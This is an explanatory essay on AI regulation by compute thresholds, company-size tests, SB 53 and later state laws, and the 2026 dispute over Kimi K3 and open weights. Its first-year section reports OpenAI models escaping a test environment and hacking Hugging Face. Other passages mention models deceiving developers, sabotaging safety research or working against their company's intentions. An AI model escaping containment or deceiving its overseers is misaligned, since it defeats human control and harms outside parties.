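Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI says around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, or roughly $500 of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices. This excludes the much larger cost of pre-training the student, but a developer who starts from free open weights doesn't have to pay that.

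Distillation is mainly a way to catch up, because a student model needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Tests on the teacher therefore give some warning of what students may soon be able to do, but they don't stop anyone from training a student. A developer that distills a closed model can publish the student's weights without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs.

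Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating every student model whose teacher was above the threshold or using a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The first option would subject some very weak models to the same rules as their teachers, including a 1.5-billion-parameter student that failed most science questions. The lower threshold would avoid that, but it would give developers an incentive to deny that they had used distillation.

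### Changes after release

Tools can make a finished model more capable without further training. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which gives a Claude model access to external tools and databases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 does much better on tests when it can use tools. Hooker made the related point that if someone can paste whole books of specialist biology into a model's input, its training compute is a poor guide to what it can do with them.

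People can also train a released model further, typically with less than 1% of the original pre-training compute. Hugging Face hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, so a regulator couldn't track them all. Pistillo and Villalobos propose ignoring fine-tuning until it reaches 15% of the original compute. They chose that figure because 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by about 2%, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from chance.

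This is stricter than the EU's one-third test for deciding when a modifier becomes a provider, and it would do more to stop a developer from disguising a large training run as fine-tuning. But it relies on loss, which is a poor measure of dangerous abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

Another method, model expansion, adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. In the cited studies, this used 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch. With a 50% saving, a model that would normally take 1.6 × 10^25 operations would take 8 × 10^24 and fall below the EU's threshold.

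Multiplying these savings together would count some gains twice, because Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year already includes some of the gains from reasoning training and from text written by stronger models.

### What should count as training compute

Even after settling on a threshold, a regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and experiments. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Developers also run many experiments and discard most of them, and some Chinese companies have used more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

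In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly all of a project's compute. Their total includes generating synthetic data and, unlike the EU's, training the teacher model and discarded versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a narrower count that also excluded discarded versions. Casper and colleagues argue that the narrower count would let companies move much of a project's compute into whatever category the rules exempted.

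Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million, but that figure left out the training of an R1 model whose outputs were used to improve V3. The criticism of the cost is fair, but including the R1 model's training probably wouldn't have changed V3's legal position. If that model's reasoning training took as much compute as R1-Zero's, it would raise V3's total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Experiments and other work would have to add another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the compute of the final run, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

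Casper and colleagues make two exceptions to the compute that developers must count. Developers could leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules didn't discourage this work. They would have to justify this in an itemized report that auditors could check. Developers could also leave out the compute behind models and data that others had published for free, because anyone can already use these and it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. To stop a company from publishing a half-trained model and then excluding its compute, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so.

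The exception for free resources would help companies that build on open weights, but it weakens the link between the count and the model's abilities. If a company downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, and added 9 × 10^24 of its own, only the company's own operations would count. The EU would add the two together, which would put the model well above its threshold.

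They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Paying people to write data is expensive but takes no compute, and a developer can instead generate the data cheaply with a model, using a lot of compute. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both a cost and a compute threshold, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying below either one.

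Some of the ambiguities that critics found in 2024 are easy to resolve. Hooker asked whether all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model should count toward training compute, but the usual formula already includes only the active ones. Other cases are still hard, such as a product that combines several separately trained models.

A stricter count doesn't remove the incentive to stay below the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to find efficient methods. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry in *Beyond FLOPs* that some companies will stop training early and release models that make more mistakes. Both effects are possible but probably small when the duty is only to report or test. Training with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so developers already have a strong reason to economize.

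### The replies, and how far smaller models trail

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom's veto, argued much as Heim and Koessler did that compute can serve as a first filter, which needn't be exact because tests follow. It added that models tend to arrive in waves of similar ability and compute. Regulators could set the threshold between two waves, test the new models, and raise the threshold if they found nothing dangerous. If reasoning models made training compute less informative, the law could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference.

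*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested from Fei-Fei Li and two other experts, later took a similar view. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommended that lawmakers make it possible to replace the measure itself as well as change the number.

These replies depend on how far models trained with less compute trail the best ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, shown in the table below. Its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points.

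| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | Not public | 158 |

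Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Heim and Koessler had predicted that post-training wouldn't close so large a gap. Kimi K2.5 closed it, though newer pre-training methods must have helped too. The model was well below the EU's compute threshold, yet it was far more capable than GPT-4, which was above it.

It didn't catch up with the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166. These figures compare open models with closed ones rather than small training runs with large ones, but both open models in the table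 took less than 10^25 operations to train.

The claim that new abilities appear first in the largest training runs has therefore mostly held up. Epoch AI still considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that efficiency can make up for having ten times less compute. But the largest single run doesn't always produce the best model, as Grok 4 shows, so the threshold needs some margin. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 would have exceeded a threshold of 10^25 but not one of 10^26, even though it was one of the strongest models in the world at release.

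A four-month lead also limits what the filter can do. A government can use it to learn that an ability exists and to give defenders some time to prepare, but not to confine the ability to models above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations with models above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered both open models in the table, and regulators could probably have handled the extra developers. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 10^23 a year later, and hundreds of models were already above that. Most of the newly covered developers would be smaller companies, universities and publishers of open weights, all of which the threshold was supposed to exempt.

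Heim and Koessler see promise in a different measure, effective compute, which multiplies training compute by an estimate of how efficiently the developer used it. In principle, this would correct for progress in efficiency, but a regulator would have to choose the multiplier, and Epoch AI's range for a single year's progress runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50.

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning is straightforward, and the EU already does it. Counting inference compute is feasible only for models that the developer runs itself, so it would not cover the open-weight models most likely to be below the threshold.

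The reply that a filter needn't be exact is convincing when the filter catches too many models, since the developer of a harmless model only loses some time on tests. It doesn't help with capable models that the filter misses, and R1 and Kimi K2.5 were both well below the thresholds. A compute filter therefore has to be combined with another way to cover such models, such as the EU's power to designate them or a rule based on capability. Heim and Koessler see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds and think the argument over which is better is misguided.

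Epoch AI also suggests regulating organizations instead of individual models. A company would then have duties for all its advanced models, including small and distilled ones, and officials wouldn't have to work out which experiments belonged to which model. But this would miss a small company that turned someone else's open weights into something more dangerous.

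## California's SB 53 and laws that add company size to compute

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same pattern. South Korea uses the same compute threshold but combines it with a risk test instead of a company-size test.

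### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training one, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

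The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reasoning training therefore passes the threshold.

It's less clear what happens if one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, concluded that a company has no duties if it only fine-tunes someone else's model. A reader replied that the compute count seems to include the original run. The definition of a frontier model supports this reply because it adds the two stages together. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, the two companies could together produce a frontier model without either being a frontier developer.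 The EU's rules have a similar gap, but the European Commission can close it by designating the model. No Californian agency has that power.

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a frontier model, with facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also can't mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff for reporting them.

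Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, secures unreleased weights and manages its internal use of its models. The company must include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These are the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

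SB 53 lets each company decide what to commit to in its framework. It doesn't ban risky releases or require a shutdown switch, as SB 1047 would have. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments, but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they can't be fined under the law if they don't.

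Legislators had weakened the bill to win over opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which include raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the legislature recommended changes. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The department may recommend criteria based on capability, but only the legislature can adopt them.

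### What open-weight developers owe

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. But open-weight developers have much less to object to than they did in SB 1047. The security duty covers only unreleased weights, and a large developer can publish a model that its own tests show to be dangerous if its framework allows this and it reports the results honestly.

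It is hard to name an open-weight developer that is above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 all took well under 10^26 operations to train, so DeepSeek and Moonshot have no obligations under SB 53 for those models, whatever their revenue. Meta earns far more than $500 million a year, so its first model above 10^26 operations would put it directly in the upper tier.

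A start-up that did fit this description would have only the basic duties. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would cost it at least $140 million in chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices, and writing the transparency report when it published the model would cost almost nothing by comparison. Reporting incidents could be harder, because an open-weight developer may never learn what happens on other people's computers. The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it.

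Out of Control's main concern for open models was that the bill required a new transparency report for any "substantially modified version" of a model without specifying who had to have modified it, so an open-weight developer might have to report on changes made by other people. California's business groups also asked for clarification, but the final text has none. The concern seems exaggerated, because the report is due when a frontier developer deploys the new version, which most naturally means a version it releases itself.

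Open-weight developers often argue that regulators should consider only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. SB 53 partly follows this approach. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's open model, so one dangerous release can't be used to justify another.

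### New York, Illinois and South Korea

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act instead measured company size by spending on computing power. According to JD Supra, it applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation clause applied far below the main threshold of 10^26 operations.

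Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended law on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final definition of a frontier model, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, depends only on training operations and doesn't mention distillation.

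The change made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but the original spending test was better targeted. It could have covered a start-up with rich investors and no sales, which the revenue test leaves in the lower tier.

New York's law does deal with modified models. A developer that reports an incident involving someone else's modified version of its model may explain the limits of what it knows, under Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

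Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig, auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. An audit can establish whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders can't easily judge from the company's own documents.

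South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The law imposes safety duties on "high-performance AI", which the government defines as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations (Cooley (2026)). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that for these duties to apply, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights.

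In South Korea, company size matters only for the separate duty to appoint a local representative. Under the draft decree, a foreign company had this duty if its total revenue reached 1 trillion won (about $750 million), its AI revenue reached 10 billion won, or it had a million daily users in the country (Mondaq). A small company can therefore have the full safety duties in South Korea, though it would have only the basic ones in California.

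| Law | Compute line | Money test | Main duties | Open weights | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | Basic report and incident reports for all; safety framework and risk assessments for the upper tier | No exemption | No special rule |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Close to California's | Incident reports can admit limited knowledge of modified versions | Clause in the original version only |
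| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Modelled on California's and New York's | Revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | Close to California's, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No special rule reported | No special rule reported |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus tests of technology and risk | None for safety duties | Risk management throughout the system's life, with reports to the ministry | No special rule reported | No special rule reported |

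### The case for regulating companies

The three American laws still apply only when a model exceeds a compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that the trigger should instead be a fact about the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

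Their main reason is that many risks come from what a company does rather than from any one model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method that a developer failed to protect, and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models under control. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent that knows little about biology and the other is weak but has dangerous biological data. A rule that covers only models above a compute threshold could miss the second model.

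Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them, or without ever doing so. A developer might have one model write the code for its successor or monitor its own security. If that model were working against the company's intentions, the damage could spread to every later system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Once a medicine has left the factory, its manufacturer's actions don't usually make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve each drug separately.

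This comparison suits closed models better than open ones. The developer of a closed model keeps running it after release, so the developer's procedures continue to affect the risk. Once a developer has published a model's weights, its later conduct matters much less, so in that respect an open-weight model is more like the medicine.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a company-based law would be easier to administer. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the developer restarted, or whether a small model should count because its design came from a larger one. States might answer such questions differently and so cover different models. Regulators also wouldn't have to define a "new" model, since a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems.

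They reject capability as a trigger for a different reason. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. A spending threshold avoids this because it applies whatever the company's tests find.

A spending test also holds up better as training gets cheaper. Falling compute prices bring more companies above a fixed compute threshold, but a company would still have to spend $1 billion to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. More companies will spend that much if AI budgets keep growing, but legislators can track changes in budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

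SB 53 is one of the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a reasonable intermediate step. A compute threshold determines which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern the whole company, including its security, governance and internal use of models. The revenue test also limits the law's reach. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, but Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only five to eight companies.

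### What a company-size test misses

Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size", according to the committee. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. They also quoted the experts Newsom had appointed after his veto, who had warned against company-wide thresholds. The experts also worried about covering large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

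DeepSeek is a poor example for this argument because R1's training compute was about 4% of SB 53's threshold, so the law would not have covered it even without the revenue test. The concern about other industries is also weak. Out of Control notes that about 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, but SB 53 affects only those that also train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most will license a model instead.

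The trade groups' principle is still sound. As Out of Control puts it, a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Anthropic supported exempting smaller companies on the grounds that they are less likely to develop powerful models. But SB 53 already excludes companies without a very large model, so the revenue test affects only those that have one.

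The better defence is that the heavier duties cost money and could discourage new competitors. That may justify sparing a small company an audit, but any company that can afford a training run above the compute threshold could cheaply summarise its risk assessments. SB 53 could have required these summaries from all such companies without burdening a typical start-up.

The revenue test is also slow because it uses the previous year's accounts. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until January 2028, even if it released the world's strongest model in early 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it sooner if it planned to spend $1 billion on research that year. Theirs is a better measure of size, though research budgets may be harder to check than revenue, especially if a company is foreign and doesn't publish its accounts.

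Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries to evade regulation. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the attempt would be obvious.

They take the problem of small developers more seriously. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the largest companies would not be enough. They admit they have no good answer to this. Strict controls on who can have such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They therefore recommend investing heavily in defences. They would still regulate the largest developers, because the most advanced systems may pose risks nobody has seen before.

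The legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. An open-weight developer that relies on the exemption therefore can't assume it will last.

### The law in its first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, said OpenAI had broken its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan (2026)). If a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, the framework called for safeguards against it deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put the new model in that category but, according to the Midas Project, had not applied the safeguards.

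OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce promises that companies write for themselves. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the law gives companies some reason to write vague ones.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim is simpler because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case over either accusation.

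A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose this, probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means damage above $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some of these categories in the 2025 amendments.

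OpenAI already counts as a large frontier developer, so a lower compute threshold or a different test of company size would not have made the incident reportable. The hack does support Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that some dangers arise inside a company before it releases anything. SB 53 partly accounts for this by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are periodic and confidential and don't replace prompt notice of a break-in.

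In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training. Wiener called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Extending the law to models in training would probably affect open-weight developers less than most rules they have fought, because before release they control their models as fully as closed developers do.

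Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027.

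## Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute over open weights

SB 53 treats open and closed models alike, but in July 2026 officials in Washington were considering a ban on open models from China. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, had alarmed them. By the end of the month, dozens of technology companies had signed a letter against restricting open weights, and Anthropic had explained why it disagreed with part of the letter.

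### How close Kimi K3 came to the best closed models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model had. About 104 billion are active for each token, according to the model card, also titled Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens, but the usual formula shows how many K3 would have needed to reach the EU's threshold:

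10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

Kimi K3 would have reached the European threshold of 10^25 operations with 16 trillion training tokens, about half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. It would have needed 160 trillion to reach the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Moonshot at first offered K3 only through its own apps and programming interface. It published the weights on 27 July under its own licence, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The licence requires high-revenue companies to get a separate agreement before reselling the model as a service. That condition would probably disqualify K3 from the EU's relief for open-source models even if K3 were below the threshold.

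Moonshot said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called the most powerful proprietary models. But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both at front-end coding, which is programming the visible part of a website, in a comparison by the evaluator Arena. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, gave K3 57 points on its general index, about three fewer than the strongest proprietary model.

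The gap was much larger in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

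The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 completed 17 steps and the best American models completed 28.5, though K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result suggests more danger to small, poorly protected companies than to well-defended ones.

### The distillation accusation

American officials thought that Moonshot had got some of K3's ability by copying. In February, Anthropic had said it found more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude linked to Moonshot, involving hundreds of fake accounts, according to the German broadcaster DW. In an April memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science office director Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese groups of using proxy accounts to extract information from American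 models.

Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied distillation on 21 July and credited K3's gains to the company's own design. The next day Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", as Acharya and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese firms and add them to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

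China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, because the companies hold what would be the best evidence, namely Anthropic's access logs, payment records and Moonshot's training data. Several AI researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distil Fable on the alleged scale. Fable 5 had come out only in June, and the US government had it taken off the market within weeks. But the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February involved earlier Claude models, so Moonshot could have distilled those models even if Kratsios was wrong about Fable.

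It is also hard to tell from K3's weak hacking results whether Moonshot copied Claude. Moonshot may have copied nothing, or it may have copied from a public version of Claude whose safeguards blocked hacking requests.

Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" and condemned only covert, large-scale copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights. By the end of July, the administration had threatened sanctions but not imposed them.

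If the accusation is true, K3 is also an example of distillation weakening compute thresholds, because its training compute total would not include the compute used to train Claude.

### The letters against a ban

On 22 July, nearly 200 American start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking them not to block access to Chinese open-weight models. The signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, they wanted targeted safeguards instead. They argued that a ban would raise costs for small companies and entrench a few dominant American suppliers. Lofgren had raised a similar concern about SB 1047.

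Larger companies followed two days later with Nvidia's three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They said this allows more companies to compete, including sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They also said customers can keep their data on their own machines and can't be locked into a single supplier.

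On security, the signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted it to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting distillation in general.

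The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Amazon. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, and by 28 July the list had 77 names. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

"Open against closed" describes the dispute poorly, because OpenAI and Google, which sell access to some of the strongest closed models, signed the same letter as Hugging Face and Mozilla. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, looks for commercial reasons for signing. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models. Replit, which sells a programming tool built on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones.

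Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

Signing the letter also committed these companies to little, because it opposes a ban on open weights but takes no position on compute thresholds or mandatory tests. A company could sign it and still support strict rules for the largest models, including open ones. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that the industry opposed a ban, but it doesn't show much about which models the companies would agree to have regulated.

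### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

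Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little bearing on that risk, since such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. His second worry was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious faults. He thought open weights could make these risks worse because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

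He proposed three measures:

- tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

The first two would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic does stand to benefit, but a ban on open-weight models would probably have protected it more directly than any of the three, and Amodei rejected a ban.

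The chip controls rely on the same link between compute and capability as a compute threshold does. Amodei argued that, because of scaling laws, China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) agreed that computing power is the only thing governments can realistically control, since chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. But chip controls would only limit what a Chinese company could train, not determine which models need testing.

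### Where the two sides disagree

| Question | The 24 July letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Do open weights help competition and customers? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| How should it deal with distillation? | Targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying | Targeted action against industrial-scale copying |
| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine a model | Not necessarily, and perhaps the opposite |
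| Does wide access favour defenders? | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Not necessarily, and he worries most about biology |
| Should developers have to test models before release? | No position | Yes, if the model is capable enough |

Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Amodei said the letter's signatories claimed that access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". They wrote, more carefully, that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", although they also stated flatly that open models strengthen defence.

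His best counterexample is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and fix it first. Defenders have no equivalent for a new virus, so evidence that openness helps network defenders mostly doesn't apply to biology.

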